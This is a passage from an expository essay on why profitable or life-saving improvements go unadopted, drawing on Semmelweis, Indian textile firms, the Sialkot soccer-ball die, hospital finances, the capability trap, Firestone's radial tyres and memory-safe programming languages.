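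By the formula above, detecting a fall from 11.4 to 1.3 per cent takes only about 90 births on each side. The first clinic had that many in ten days. Yet most of Europe's leading obstetricians rejected Semmelweis's conclusions.

Part of the reason doctors did not adopt Semmelweis's handwashing is that the first published results were much weaker than the later ones. A friend of his published them in late 1847, after seven months. Lynøe and colleagues explain that staff were then washing only on entering the clinic, not between patients, and had carried an infection from a woman with cancer of the womb to others on the ward. The death rate for those months was 3.04 per cent. The rate for the previous five months was given as 5.6 per cent, but this is probably an error, because Semmelweis's table lists 912 births for February where 312 would fit the other months. Using 312 raises the earlier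 rate to 7.8 per cent. The far better results for 1848 were not published until 1861. Semmelweis disliked writing, and in 1849 he turned down an invitation to present his findings to Vienna's medical society.

Johann Klein, who ran the clinic, attributed the drop from 5.6 to 3.04 per cent to natural variation. If the deaths were independent, a drop that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times. But childbed fever came in outbreaks. In 1841 the first clinic's monthly death rate had ranged from 0.74 to 22.55 per cent, so Klein's objection was more reasonable at the time than it now sounds.

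What happened later is harder to excuse. Klein had the 1848 figures for his own clinic and still did not extend Semmelweis's appointment. News had also spread abroad by January 1852, when *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, a short unsigned journal notice, called the evidence "overwhelming testimony". But in Vienna, Semmelweis's successors disagreed with his theory and the staff kept up the washing half-heartedly. By 1854 the death rate in the first clinic was back to 9.1 per cent. Anyone who saw that figure without a record of how well the staff were washing could have taken it as evidence that washing didn't work.

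Lynøe and colleagues think that blame was a major reason for the resistance. To accept the results, doctors had to admit that they had killed thousands of women and that midwives were safer. Lister's spray, by contrast, was aimed at germs in the air, which fitted the old theory of bad air and didn't imply that anyone was to blame. This is plausible, but nobody can measure how much the blame mattered compared with the unfamiliar theory or the botched first report. Many clinics adopted the chlorine wash while rejecting Semmelweis's explanation for it, which suggests that doctors objected at least partly to the explanation.

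A doctor would not discover the benefit from daily work because it was invisible there, but that doesn't explain why Klein, who had the numbers, let the practice lapse. More data would probably not have changed his mind, because the evidence threatened his reputation as well as his theory.

### Profitable practices that factory owners did not use

People can also overlook improvements that would make them money. Economists tested this in 2008 with 17 large textile firms near Mumbai that ran 28 plants in total. The factory floors were often dirty, the yarn stores were disorganised, and 19 per cent of the workforce did nothing but check and mend faulty cloth. J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India* describes how the researchers randomly chose 11 of the firms to receive free help from an international consultancy.

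The consultants spent about a month examining plants in both groups and gave each plant a report with recommendations. They then spent four more months in the chosen firms' plants, helping introduce 38 practices that were standard in America, Europe and Japan. Some were simple, such as recording defects, maintaining the looms and keeping the floor tidy, which also reduces accidents.

*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2013) found that the practices raised productivity by 17 per cent in the first year. J-PAL estimates the extra profit at about $325,000 a year for each plant. The consulting would have cost around $250,000 at market rates, so it would have paid for itself within a year.

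The researchers found that lack of information was the main reason the firms had not done all this before. Owners had usually heard of the common practices, such as measuring defects, but did not believe they would raise profits. They often had not heard of the rarer ones, such as daily factory meetings. Many owners thought their quality was already so good that recording defects was pointless, and without records they were unlikely to discover they were wrong. J-PAL calls this evidence speculative, and it relies on reasons the consultants themselves wrote down. Competition did not correct the mistake either. Bloom and colleagues found that well-run firms could not easily grow and drive out the others, because their owners had limited time for managing.

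Telling the owners was not enough. The comparison firms received the same kind of report, but the firms that also got hands-on help did much better. The consultants often persuaded doubtful owners by first trying a practice, such as regular maintenance, on a few machines, much as a surgeon might try ether on one patient. This works only for benefits that show up quickly.

When Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned nine years after the experiment, they found that the original plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still well ahead of the comparison plants (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020). Many practices had spread to other plants in the same firm, but few had spread to other firms. This would be expected if owners copied what they had seen work and competitors could not see the results. The most common reasons for dropping a practice included managers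 leaving and directors lacking time. A new manager who never saw the factory before the change may not realise what problems the practice prevents.

### Making prevented harm visible

The simplest remedy is to pool records. Thirty surgeons who each do 300 operations a year would together reach the 3,640 operations in about five months, instead of the 12 years one surgeon needs. Pooling would not have helped the Indian nurse, though, unless somebody also checked on the babies after they went home.

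Another approach is to count near misses, which are more common than deaths. These are errors that could have hurt someone but didn't, as when a nurse notices in time that the surgeon has marked the wrong leg. If near misses were ten times as common as deaths and fell in the same proportion, from 15 to 8 per cent of operations, a surgeon would need only about 320 operations, or roughly a year's work, before the precaution and the same number after it to detect the improvement. This assumes that near misses and deaths have the same causes, which may not be true. The count also depends on staff reporting near misses, so a hospital that encourages reporting will get more reports even if it has become safer. Near-miss reports are therefore better for finding hazards than for judging whether a precaution has worked.

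Fast feedback can have a large effect when the problem is frequent. Before the Indian experiment, menders repaired faulty cloth but nobody traced the fault, so a bad loom could spoil cloth for weeks. Under the new system, staff recorded each defect by type, and managers reviewed the records every day and dealt with the cause. Defects fell by about half, according to J-PAL, although other new practices, such as maintenance and bonuses, probably contributed. Cloth defects happen every day, so managers could soon see that the records were worth keeping. A hospital can learn just as quickly whether patients received their antibiotics on time, but not whether that saved a life.

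## When those who must change do not receive the gain

Good records help only if the people who keep them want the improvement to succeed. A worker who would earn less under a new method has a reason to report that it doesn't work, even after seeing that it does. Split incentives like this one also arise between organisations. A hospital pays to prevent an infection, but much of the saving may go to the patient's insurer. A software company bears little of the cost when a flaw in its program lets thieves into a customer's computers.

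The adoption inequality assumes a single decision-maker, but in practice several people can block a change, and each has a different a and b. An owner may receive nearly all of the performance gain while the machine operators receive none of it and have to work harder.

### A die that wasted less material

The cleanest test of a split incentive comes from soccer-ball factories in Pakistan. The invention there saved material and had nothing to do with safety, but its benefits were easy to count. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2015), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, studied the city of Sialkot, where about 135 firms make 30 million balls a year. The usual ball has 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons, which cutters stamp out of sheets of artificial leather with a metal die and a hydraulic press. Hexagons fit together without gaps, so cutting them wastes only about 8 per cent of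 the sheet. Pentagons leave gaps, and even experienced cutters wasted 20 to 24 per cent.

The researchers first hired a consultant to find an improvement, but the consultant found none. Then one of the researchers, Eric Verhoogen, noticed an unfamiliar cutting pattern in a YouTube video of a Chinese factory. He and his wife, the architect Annalisa Guzzini, designed a die based on it. With this die, neighbouring pentagons share half an edge instead of a whole one, and a sheet yields about 272 pentagons instead of about 250.

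The new die lowers total costs by about 1 per cent, which matters in an industry with profit margins of about 8 per cent. The median firm stood to save $413 a month, even if its cutters took twice as long to cut the pentagons and it paid them for all the extra time. The die and the matching changes to printing and finishing cost about $208, and the median firm could recover its outlay in 43 days.

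In May 2012 the researchers randomly divided 132 firms into three groups. They gave 35 firms the die, a blueprint and a half-hour demonstration, 18 firms $300 in cash, and the remaining 79 nothing. They expected the first group to adopt the die so quickly that the interesting question would be how it spread to the other firms. After 15 months, only six of the 132 firms had made more than 1,000 balls with it.

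### What the cutters stood to lose

More than 90 per cent of the firms paid their cutters by the piece, so these cutters earned less if they slowed down and got nothing extra for saving leather. In later tests, cutting a sheet took an average of 2 minutes 52 seconds with the new die and about 2 minutes 15 seconds with the old one. If pentagons take up a third of the cutting time, as Atkin and colleagues assume, a cutter earning $150 a month would lose at most about $12 a month. The median firm would save $149 a month for each cutter it employed.

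The cutters didn't know this in advance. A cutter who feared that pentagons would take twice as long would have expected to lose about $38 a month, a quarter of the usual pay.

When the researchers asked 18 of the firms that had received the die why they weren't using it, ten said the main reason was that their cutters were unwilling. The only adopter outside that group, one of the largest firms in the city, bought 32 of the dies in 15 months. This may be partly because it paid its cutters a fixed monthly salary plus a bonus, so they had much less to lose by slowing down.

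In September 2013, the researchers ran a second experiment with the 31 firms from the first group that were still in business. They reminded every owner about the die and offered another demonstration. In 15 of the firms, chosen at random, they also explained to the owner why workers might resist, and offered a bonus of $150 to one cutter and $120 to one printer, roughly a month's earnings for each. (Printers have to adjust because the pentagons come off the new die joined differently.) To earn the bonus, the workers had to show the owner within a month that they could use the die properly. The cutter had to get 272 pentagons out of a sheet in three minutes.

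| | Firms | Adopted the die |
|---|---|---|
| **First experiment, after 15 months** | | |
| Received the die | 35 | 5 |
| Received $300 | 18 | 0 |
| Received nothing | 79 | 1 |
| **Second experiment, firms not yet using the die, after about six months** | | |
| Reminder and offer of bonuses | 13 | 5 |
| Reminder only | 13 | 0 |

Only five firms newly adopted the die, all of them in the group offered bonuses. If the bonuses had made no difference, the chance of this happening would be about 2 per cent. One firm in the other group adopted the die during the following six months.

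### Other explanations for the result

The die was probably as good as the researchers thought. Direct counts of the pentagons from each sheet support this, as do the large firm's repeated orders. Simple ignorance can't explain the low take-up among the 35 firms, because the researchers had shown each of them how the die worked.

A more serious possibility is that the bonuses simply made adoption cheaper. The bonuses and the $50 that the researchers gave each owner for overheads such as electricity came to $320 a firm. But the firms already had a free die, and most would have recovered their remaining costs within weeks. Even counting the bonuses as a necessary expense, adoption would have made financial sense for most firms unless they faced interest rates above 14 per cent a month, and they reported rates of 9 to 25 per cent a year.

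Owners may also have faced burdens that nobody measured, such as the trouble of changing a routine. Atkin and colleagues estimated how large these would have to be to explain the low take-up in the first experiment, then calculated what a $320 subsidy would do. If owners gave the die at least a 5 per cent chance of working as described, the subsidy would raise adoption by 10 percentage points or less. The actual rise was 32 points. The predicted rise comes close, at 24 points, only if owners put the chance at 1 per cent, which would be extreme scepticism about a die they had seen working in their own factory.

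The reminder alone had no effect in the first six months, so the bonuses did more than draw attention to the die. However, only the owners in the bonus group heard why their cutters might resist. That explanation could have contributed to the result, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the bonuses.

### Why the owners did not simply order the change

A manager can usually tell people to use a new method, but first has to believe that it is worth using, and in Sialkot the people who knew most about dies were the cutters. One owner told the researchers that the new die produced only two to four extra pentagons a sheet. The researchers then went to the cutting room without the owner, where the firm's cutter got 279 pentagons from a sheet and privately admitted to getting 10 to 12 extra. When the owner came in and asked, the cutter said two to four. The owner then asked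 to see a sheet cut, the cutter got 275 pentagons from it, and the firm adopted the die.

Owners who trusted cutters' opinion of a new die had learned to do so from experience, even though the cutters had an obvious interest in the answer. Cutters and owners usually want the same thing. Both would reject a die that was slow and saved nothing, and both would welcome a faster one. They disagree only about a die that saves material but slows the cutter down. In 1994, Sialkot's firms began using a die that cut two pentagons at once. All 14 owners who could remember how long adoption took said they had adopted it within six months, and 23 out of 24 recalled no resistance from cutters.

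A made-up example shows how a very good change can fail in this way. Suppose a change is worth 105 to the owner but requires extra effort that leaves the operators 5 worse off, for a net gain of 100. The owner thinks that only one such proposal in five works as promised, and that trying one that doesn't work wastes 30. Trying the change without more information has an expected value of 0.2 × 105 − 0.8 × 30 = −3, so the owner first asks the operators whether it would work. They can see that it would, but if they say so, the owner will adopt it and they will be 5 worse off. They say it wouldn't work, and the owner drops the idea.

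Any payment to the operators has to depend on the change working. A flat payment of 10 would not help, because they would keep all 10 if they advised against the change and have only 5 left, after the extra effort, if they recommended it. If the owner instead promises 10 once the savings appear, operators who recommend a good change gain 5, and operators who recommend a bad one do the extra work unpaid. The owner can then believe their recommendation, and keeps 95 if the change works.

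The Sialkot bonus worked in much the same way, since the cutter earned it by revealing what the die could do. It was also a one-off payment for a loss that might be permanent, and $150 covers about a year of losing $12 a month. One cutter turned the offer down, saying that the owner would never pay for the extra panels and that the money wasn't worth "all the tensions in future".

Owners could have offered such payments themselves, and one said he had paid his cutter about a dollar a day extra. But most firms rarely changed their pay rates. Of 24 firms with full records, ten did not change the head cutter's rate over 13 months in which prices rose by 8.4 per cent. Owners most often said they did not reward use of the die because workers would then expect extra money for other things. That worry can easily outweigh the benefits of a die the owner already believes is nearly useless.

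Orders also work less well in safety because managers often can't see whether anyone is following them. An owner can count the pentagons left over at the end of the day, but a hospital that orders its surgeons to use a checklist receives a completed form. The recordings from Denmark and Belgium showed that such a form can be poor evidence that the surgeons used the checklist properly.

### How a hospital can lose money by preventing harm

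Hospitals also have a split incentive, because insurers pay more for patients who need more treatment. Eappen and colleagues (2013), in *Relationship between occurrence of surgical complications and hospital finances*, examined all 34,256 inpatient operations in 2010 at a non-profit group of 12 hospitals in the southern United States. About 5 per cent of patients had a major complication. For each patient, the researchers calculated the contribution margin, which is the hospital's revenue minus costs that vary with treatment, such as drugs and supplies.

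On average, a surgical complication raised the hospital's margin on a patient by $8,084. For privately insured patients, the margin was $55,953 with a complication and $16,936 without one. For patients on Medicare, the government insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65, it was $3,629 with a complication and $1,880 without. Complications lowered the margin for patients on Medicaid, the scheme for people on low incomes, and for those who paid their own bills, but these two groups made up only about a tenth of the total. In Harvard's *Patients with surgical complications provide greater hospital profit margins* (2013), lead author Sunil Eappen said that the health care system "perversely penalized" reducing harm.

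But in the same paper, a complication lowered the average margin by $7,435 once the hospitals' fixed costs, such as buildings and permanent staff, were divided among the patients. *The impact of complications following open colectomy on hospital finances*, a smaller study of 276 bowel operations at the University of Pennsylvania, helps explain how both figures can be true. It used the rates that Medicare would pay.

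| Average per patient | No complication | Complication | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment to the hospital | $23,231 | $35,651 | +$12,420 |
| Variable costs | $8,535 | $17,848 | +$9,313 |
| Payment minus variable costs | $14,696 | $17,803 | +$3,107 |
| Share of fixed costs | $14,516 | $30,339 | +$15,823 |
| Payment minus all costs | about $130 | about −$12,530 | about −$12,660 |

If the hospital prevents a complication, the patient goes home earlier, but the hospital still pays $15,823 in fixed costs, such as the building and permanent staff. It loses $12,420 in payments and saves $9,313 in variable costs, which leaves it $3,107 worse off. The fixed costs become a saving only if the hospital can use the empty bed for another patient or eventually run with fewer beds.

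Whether prevention pays therefore depends on how full the hospital is. *Impact of surgical complications on hospital costs and revenues*, an analysis of 74,103 Medicare claims from 2016 to 2020, found that patients with complications stayed an average of 12.4 days, compared with 4.0 days for other patients. Preventing one complication would free a bed for about two more ordinary patients. At the average margin in Eappen and colleagues' data, those two patients would bring in about $15,300, well above the $8,084 the hospital would give up by preventing the complication. This estimate is rough because it combines two sets of patients. A full hospital would usually profit from preventing complications, while one with empty beds would often lose money.

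According to the Medicare analysis, hospitals lose about $4,700 on each patient with complications, compared with a surplus of about $500 on each other patient. Several of its authors work for Philips, which sells hospital equipment, but the result is consistent with the other two studies because it includes fixed costs. A manager with empty beds and a budget to balance this year would still be right to worry about the contribution margin.

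### What happened when Medicare changed its payments

In 2008 Medicare stopped paying hospitals for treating certain preventable complications that began during the patient's stay. *Evaluation of Clinical and Economic Outcomes Following Implementation of a Medicare Pay-for-Performance* (Kim, White and colleagues, 2021) used 1.3 million hospital stays from 2004 to 2017 to compare operations that the rule covered, such as spinal surgery and joint replacements, with gallbladder and appendix operations, which it did not. For the covered operations, wound infections fell by 0.3 percentage points, hospital stays by half a day and costs by 8.1 per cent relative to the comparison operations. Blood clots and deaths did not improve.

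The effect on infections is uncertain. Infections fell by 0.15 percentage points in the targeted operations and rose by 0.14 points in the others, and either change alone could easily be due to chance. Fewer infections also cannot explain the lower costs. Kim and colleagues put the extra cost of a surgical complication at about $20,000, so preventing three infections per 1,000 patients would save about $60 a patient, whereas the 8 per cent saving on a typical $16,000 stay is nearly $1,300. Most of the saving probably came from sending patients without complications home sooner.

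Since October 2014 Medicare has also penalised the quarter of hospitals with the highest rates of infections and other hospital-acquired conditions. They lose 1 per cent of their Medicare payments for inpatient care, according to the University of Michigan's *New analysis outlines policy considerations for improving federal Hospital-Acquired Condition Reduction Program*. In a study of 8.9 million surgical patients, described in the trade publication OR Manager, these conditions became rarer after the government announced the penalties, but they had already been declining. Studies with a comparison group are less encouraging. *Evaluation of hospital-acquired conditions reduction program in surgical procedures* (Gai, 2025) found no detectable effect on infections after colon surgery and hysterectomy, though its data cover only the first year of penalties. Another study, reported by Rapaport,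 found that 708 penalised hospitals did not become safer afterwards.

The penalty's design may be partly to blame. Vsevolozhskaya, Manz and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement matters*, suspect that Medicare changed the scoring rules so often that the penalties didn't track performance well. The cut-off also gives most hospitals little reason to improve, because a hospital comfortably outside the worst quarter pays no penalty whether or not it improves. The sums are also modest. A hospital with $100 million a year in Medicare inpatient payments would lose $1 million. If it had empty beds, preventing about 124 complications, at an average of $8,084 each, would cost it just as much.

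Even a better penalty would fall on the hospital, while the surgical team does the extra work. If the checklist does prevent complications, a hospital that wants teams to use it properly has to make it worth their while, as the researchers' bonuses did for the cutters in Sialkot. A bonus for fewer deaths would mostly reward luck, since one team sees so few deaths. A simpler option is to add the three minutes or so that the checks take to the time allotted for each operation, so that doing them all doesn't make a team finish late.

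## Organisations built around the older method

A firm can pass up an improvement even when nobody inside it would lose by the change. Workers at BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, knew for eight years how to stop burning off butane as waste. When a team finally did it in the 1990s, the job took two weeks and cost $5,000, and it saved $1.5 million a year and reduced pollution. Repenning and Sterman (2001) report in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* that most of the equipment was already on site. Unlike the cutters in Sialkot, who were protecting their pay, these workers believed that they had no time for improvements and could never make a difference.

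Organisational inertia is a firm's tendency to carry on as before because its routines, skills, promotions and customers all fit the old method. It is easy to confuse with a high switching cost. A software company that would have to rewrite millions of lines of old code may be right to leave it alone, because K in the adoption inequality is too large. A firm held back by inertia doesn't change even though the gain exceeds K and W. The two look the same from outside, so a convincing claim of inertia needs evidence that the firm knew about the improvement and could afford it.

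### Working harder and working smarter

Repenning and Sterman built their model from two improvement efforts at a large carmaker, and say they have since seen the same pattern in almost every organisation they studied. In the model, a team's output is the hours it spends working multiplied by its capability, the amount of usable work it does per hour. Maintenance, training and tracing the causes of defects raise capability, but only after a delay. Without them, capability slowly declines as machines wear and procedures go out of date.

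When output falls short of the target, managers can press people to work more or give them time to improve the process. Pressure works at once, but people soon run out of breaks and evenings to give up, and the extra working hours then come out of maintenance and training. Capability doesn't drop straight away, so for a while the shortcut seems harmless. Then output falls short again, managers apply more pressure, and the team has even less time for improvement. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap. The loop can also run the other way, since a more capable team meets its targets sooner and has hours to spare.

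Some invented numbers show how this plays out. A crew has 1,000 hours a month. It spends 800 making parts, at 10 good parts an hour, and 200 on improvement. Capability decays by 10 per cent a month, and every 100 hours of improvement add 0.5 parts an hour from the next month on:

next month's capability = 0.9 × this month's capability + 0.005 × improvement hours

With 200 improvement hours, the gain and the decay cancel out, and the crew makes 8,000 parts every month. The table shows the crew's output if the manager changes the hours in month 1.

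| Month | Improvement cut to 100 hours | Improvement raised to 300 hours | Improvement cut as far as needed to make 9,000 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,000 | 7,000 | 9,000 |
| 2 | 8,550 | 7,350 | 9,000 |
| 3 | 8,150 | 7,670 | 8,810 |
| 4 | 7,780 | 7,950 | 7,930 |
| 5 | 7,450 | 8,200 | 7,140 |
| 6 | 7,160 | 8,430 | 6,420 |
| 7 | 6,890 | 8,640 | 5,780 |
| 8 | 6,650 | 8,830 | 5,200 |

Raising improvement time reduces output by a total of about 2,000 parts over the first four months, which the crew makes up by month 8. The gain continues after that, and output eventually settles at 10,500 parts a month, compared with 4,500 if the manager cuts improvement time to 100 hours. But a manager who cuts it gets 17 per cent more parts in the first three months than one who raises it, and is still ahead on total output after six. Someone who changes jobs every six months would therefore leave with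 a better record by cutting improvement time.

The last column shows the trap. The manager comes to expect the first month's 9,000 parts every month. By month 3 the crew spends every hour on production and still misses the target.

### Why managers don't notice

Repenning and Sterman argue that managers who go through this cycle a few times usually learn the wrong lesson. Suppose a manager thinks the staff are slacking and demands six more hours of work a week from each. They find two hours by taking fewer breaks and four by skipping training and improvement work. The manager sees only that output rose by six hours' worth, and so overestimates their idle time threefold. When capability decays months later, the staff seem to be slacking again.

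Staff make this worse by hiding their shortcuts. At one firm, engineers called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club", because everyone overstated their progress and hoped someone else's defects would be found first. A project leader told Repenning and Sterman that he had been promoted for rescuing programmes in trouble, and people promoted that way tend to promote others like themselves. Someone whose maintenance prevents a breakdown has no visible result to point to, and neither does a surgeon whose checklist prevents a death.

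The best evidence for the model comes from the chemical company Du Pont. In 1991 its managers found that, relative to the value of its plants, it spent 10 to 30 per cent more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, yet its plants ran 10 to 15 per cent less of the time. Mechanics were too busy repairing breakdowns to prevent them. A team turned the model into a simulation, similar to a board game, in which people ran a plant for a few hours and watched costs rise before they fell. Maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 per cent in plants that took up the programme and rose by 7 per cent in 23 comparable plants that didn't. Plants weren't assigned to the programme at random, so the ones that joined may have had better managers to begin with.

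The Lima refinery ran the same workshops from 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30 per cent in the first six months, which managers had been through in the game and were ready for. Over the following years the average time between pump failures went from 12 months to 58, and safety incidents and lost hours fell to a quarter of their earlier level. These figures come largely from industry conference papers, and BP announced in 1996 that it would close the refinery, so fear for their jobs may have motivated the staff as much as anything they learned. (A buyer took it over in 1998.)

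The cases support the model's basic claim that firms can escape the trap by accepting a temporary loss. They don't show how common the trap is, because the researchers didn't pick firms at random, and a firm that kept up its maintenance would have had less reason to invite them in.

### The radial tyre

The American tyre industry is a harder case, because the change was expensive and required other companies to take part. Until the late 1960s nearly all American cars ran on bias-ply tyres, in which the supporting cords run diagonally from one rim to the other. In a radial tyre the cords run straight across, and belts of steel or fabric under the tread hold it flat against the road. *The Eclipse of the U.S. Tire Industry* (Rajan, Volpin and Zingales, 2000) puts the life of a bias-ply tyre at about 12,000 miles and that of a radial at 40,000. Radials also braked and cornered better and gripped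 better in the wet. They cut fuel use by more than 3 per cent, according to *The Radial Revolution* in Invention & Technology. Their one drawback for drivers was a firmer ride on smooth roads.

The French company Michelin began selling radial tyres in the late 1940s. By 1970 nearly all tyres sold in France were radials, compared with about 2 per cent in the United States. American firms must have known about them, since Goodyear, Firestone and Uniroyal had been making radials in Europe since the late 1950s.

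They did have good reasons to wait. Radials needed new machines for building and curing the tyre, 20 to 35 per cent more labour, and materials that cost 35 per cent more. Radials also needed different cars. Firestone engineers tried a set on a small Ford in 1963, and one recalled that hitting an expansion joint would "knock your teeth out". Two years later, Jacques Bajer, an engineer at Ford, showed that the problem was largely the car. He fitted a Ford Falcon with softer rubber mountings that let the wheels move back slightly over bumps, and insulated the drive shaft against noise. A colleague found that it completely outclassed the ordinary Falcon. But Ford's executives thought radials were too expensive, and when the tyre maker Goodrich tried to launch them in 1965, the carmakers wouldn't redesign their suspensions.

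Radials' long life also hurt the firms that made them. In 1968 Michelin offered Ford radials for the Lincoln Continental at $19.37 each, less than $5 more than bias-ply tyres. At those prices and typical lifetimes, 1,000 miles used up about $1.20 of each bias-ply tyre but only 48 cents of each radial. A tyre maker that switched all its customers to radials would lose about 60 per cent of its revenue for the same amount of driving, mostly from replacement tyres, which were more profitable than tyres sold to carmakers.

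So the American firms chose a compromise. In 1967 Goodyear launched a bias-ply tyre with added belts. It lasted about 24,000 miles, and factories could make it after fairly cheap changes to their existing machines. By 1970, 86 per cent of new American cars had belted bias tyres.

### Firestone's response

Michelin had almost no American car-tyre business to lose. It started selling radials through the retailer Sears in 1966, its tyres became standard on the 1970 Lincoln, and it then opened a plant in Nova Scotia. Radials rose from under 1 per cent of the tyres on new American cars in 1971 to 64 per cent in 1975. The oil crisis of late 1973 probably sped up the switch to radials but didn't start it. Rajan and colleagues cite a trade magazine's 1972 forecast that radials would reach 65 per cent by 1976.

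Firestone was the second-largest American tyre maker. In *The Dynamics of Standing Still* (1999), the business historian Donald Sull argues that the firm responded to the arrival of radials by doing more of what had worked before, rather than by freezing. Its managers' assumptions and values, its internal procedures and its long relationships with customers and employees all limited what it could do. The company had few outsiders to challenge it, and its first outside director without close ties to the Firestone family joined the board in 1972. It was also unusually loyal to its staff, and in 1973 it paid a $3 million ransom for a middle manager kidnapped in Argentina. Such loyalty makes it hard to close factories, and a firm has to close them when its new tyre lasts three times as long as the old one.

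Firestone adapted the machines that made its belted bias tyres to get its steel-belted radial, the Firestone 500, into production ahead of competitors. The Center for Auto Safety's *Firestone 500 Steel Belted Radials* says production began almost two years before Firestone had fully installed proper radial machinery. The rubber didn't stick well to the steel. Knowledge at Wharton's *Firestone's Second Big Tire Blowout* quotes a quality manager's 1972 memo about a test tyre on which "the rubber peeled cleanly from the wire". Firestone kept selling the 500 while it tried to fix it. By March 1978 it had made 23.5 million, and customers had returned 17.5 per cent of them for a replacement or refund, compared with 5.5 per cent of its other radials.

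In late 1978 the government pressed Firestone into a recall. The Center for Auto Safety puts the recall at 14.5 million tyres, while Time's *Firestone rolls them back* gives a maximum of 7.5 million, perhaps because many of the tyres had already worn out. The government linked 41 deaths to the failures.

Bill VandeWater, a Firestone engineer interviewed in Invention & Technology's *Getting It Wrong*, blamed rust for the tyre failures. Salt water got in through cuts in the tread and spread along the steel cords until the layers separated, which usually took a year or more. A bias-ply tyre would have worn out before then, so Firestone had never needed to test for slow damage. If he is right, the old machines were not the whole problem, because Firestone had also kept its old ways of testing. He also said that other manufacturers had similar failures but replaced the tyres without an argument,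 whereas Firestone blamed its customers.

### Inertia or sensible caution?

Rajan and colleagues think the American firms acted rationally and in their own interest. Foreign firms had already paid for their radial factories, while the Americans would have to pay for theirs just as the car market was getting worse. On this view, adapting existing machines was a reasonable way to avoid scrapping equipment that Firestone had just bought.

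This explanation seems right for the years before 1970. All the big American firms held back, so nothing peculiar to Firestone's culture can explain the delay, and Goodrich failed when it moved to radials without the carmakers. Until Michelin arrived, switching to radials would probably have left a firm worse off. After that, a firm that refused to make them would lose the sale, so it no longer made sense to compare radials with the old, more profitable tyres.

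It explains Firestone's later behaviour less well. Firestone could afford new machinery, because it entered the 1970s with the lowest debt relative to assets of the big five, and its earnings covered its interest payments seven times. Goodyear, which depended on tyres just as heavily, invested in new plants, closed old ones and stayed independent. Firestone's leaders also had a personal stake in the result. Sull notes that Richard Riley, chairman during the recall, owned over three times as many shares as John Nevin, the successor who restructured the company.

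Sull, Tedlow and Rosenbloom (1997) report in *Managerial Commitments and Technological Change in the US Tire Industry* that the five largest American firms invested heavily in radials even though they expected poor returns, which one wouldn't predict if they were only protecting their capital. The paper attributes this to managers favouring technologies, and ways of introducing them, that fit their existing commitments. A firm committed to supplying Detroit's carmakers would then make radials once the carmakers wanted them, and one committed to its factories would try to make them on the old machines. Existing commitments can therefore lead a firm to adopt a new technology as well as to resist it.

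Sull's account therefore explains how Firestone switched more convincingly than why it waited. Even its explanation of the switch rests mostly on comparing two companies, and the decision to use the old machines looks worse now than it did in 1971, when nobody knew how the tyres would turn out.

### What gets firms to change

The entry of a new competitor is the best-supported explanation for the switch to radials in the tyre case. Rajan and colleagues point out that tyre makers in Italy, Germany and Britain also switched quickly, and that Michelin sold radials in all three countries. But the market shares they cite for Michelin there, of 21 to 30 per cent, date from the 1970s, so they may be as much a result of the switch as a cause. Boyd, of the University of Houston, instead credits the American switch to Consumer Reports, which endorsed radials in 1968. That endorsement can't have been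 enough by itself, since the chairman of General Motors was still ruling out an early switch in 1971. A new competitor also changes what an established firm stands to lose, so a quick response to one doesn't prove that inertia caused the earlier delay.

A crisis can help a firm change or make change harder. After the recall, Firestone brought in Nevin from the electronics firm Zenith, and he quickly closed plants. The Center for Auto Safety credits the change of management with a second recall, of 5 million more tyres, in 1980. In Repenning and Sterman's model, though, pressure causes the trap. They describe how cost-cutting after the 1973 oil crisis led chemical plants to give up preventive maintenance, and how later cuts at Du Pont took people away from the programme that was fixing the problem. A crisis probably helps only if it leaves the firm with enough time and money to get through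 the drop in performance.

Some economists expected hostile takeovers to shut outdated plants that managers would not close. Rajan and colleagues tested this using data on American tyre factories up to 1993, and found that acquired plants were no more likely to close than others. Most closures came before the wave of takeovers in the 1980s. The data include only 13 closures, so the study could have missed a moderate effect, but the timing alone makes takeovers an unlikely cause of the closures.

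Another common suggestion is to develop the new method in a separate unit, away from the habits of the main business. The European subsidiaries of the American tyre makers were similar to such units, and had made radials for over a decade while their parent companies kept making bias-ply tyres at home. Having the skill somewhere in the company was not enough. Goodyear did better after 1972, when it appointed a chief executive who had worked with radials in its European subsidiary and who insisted on new factories. However, this is only one company, and it also spent more of its revenue on research than Firestone did, 2.4 per cent against 1.5.

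## Switching costs: memory-safe languages and safe database queries

The tyre makers' old method was built into their machines. A software company's old method is built into code it has already written, and much of that code is in C or C++. Both languages let a program read or write memory it should not touch, and attackers use such errors to steal data or take over a computer. Wallach (2026), in *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all*, puts memory-safety flaws at roughly 70 per cent of reported vulnerabilities in critical software such as Google Chrome and Microsoft Windows. (Wallach runs a programme on the problem at DARPA, the American military's research agency.)

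A memory-safe language has rules that prevent these errors. Rust is one such language. It performs about as well as C, and Google's programmers now seem to work faster in it. It therefore looks like a dominant improvement, but mainly for new code, where the switching cost is mostly training. Existing code must be rewritten, which until recently cost far more than it was worth in most cases.

### How a program writes past the end of a buffer

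This C code, adapted from one of Wallach's examples, checks an eight-character password.

```c
int allowed = 0;
char typed[8];
strcpy(typed, input);
if (strcmp(typed, secret) == 0) allowed = 1;
if (allowed) unlock();
```

The second line sets aside a buffer, which is a stretch of memory with room for eight characters. The third line copies in whatever the user typed. The copying stops only at the end of the input, however small the buffer is. If someone types twelve letters, the first eight fill the buffer and the other four go into whatever comes next in memory. Depending on how the memory is laid out, that may be `allowed`. Its value is then no longer zero, so the program unlocks for a wrong password. (Even the right password overruns the buffer by one byte, because C adds a zero to mark the end of a piece of text.)

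In Rust, a list or a piece of text carries its own length. The program checks each position against that length and stops if the position is out of bounds.

Bounds checks don't catch a program that keeps using memory after freeing it, when that memory may already hold other data. Rust prevents this through ownership. Each piece of data has one owner at a time, and the program frees the memory automatically when the owner goes out of scope.

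```rust
let a = String::from("hello");
let b = a;
println!("{a}");
```

The second line moves the text from `a` to `b`. The third line tries to print `a`, which no longer owns anything, so the compiler (the tool that turns source code into a runnable program) rejects the code. Other parts of a program can borrow data without owning it, but the borrowing must end before the owner goes away, and nothing else may change the data while a borrower is reading it. The compiler checks these rules before the program runs, so they don't slow it down.

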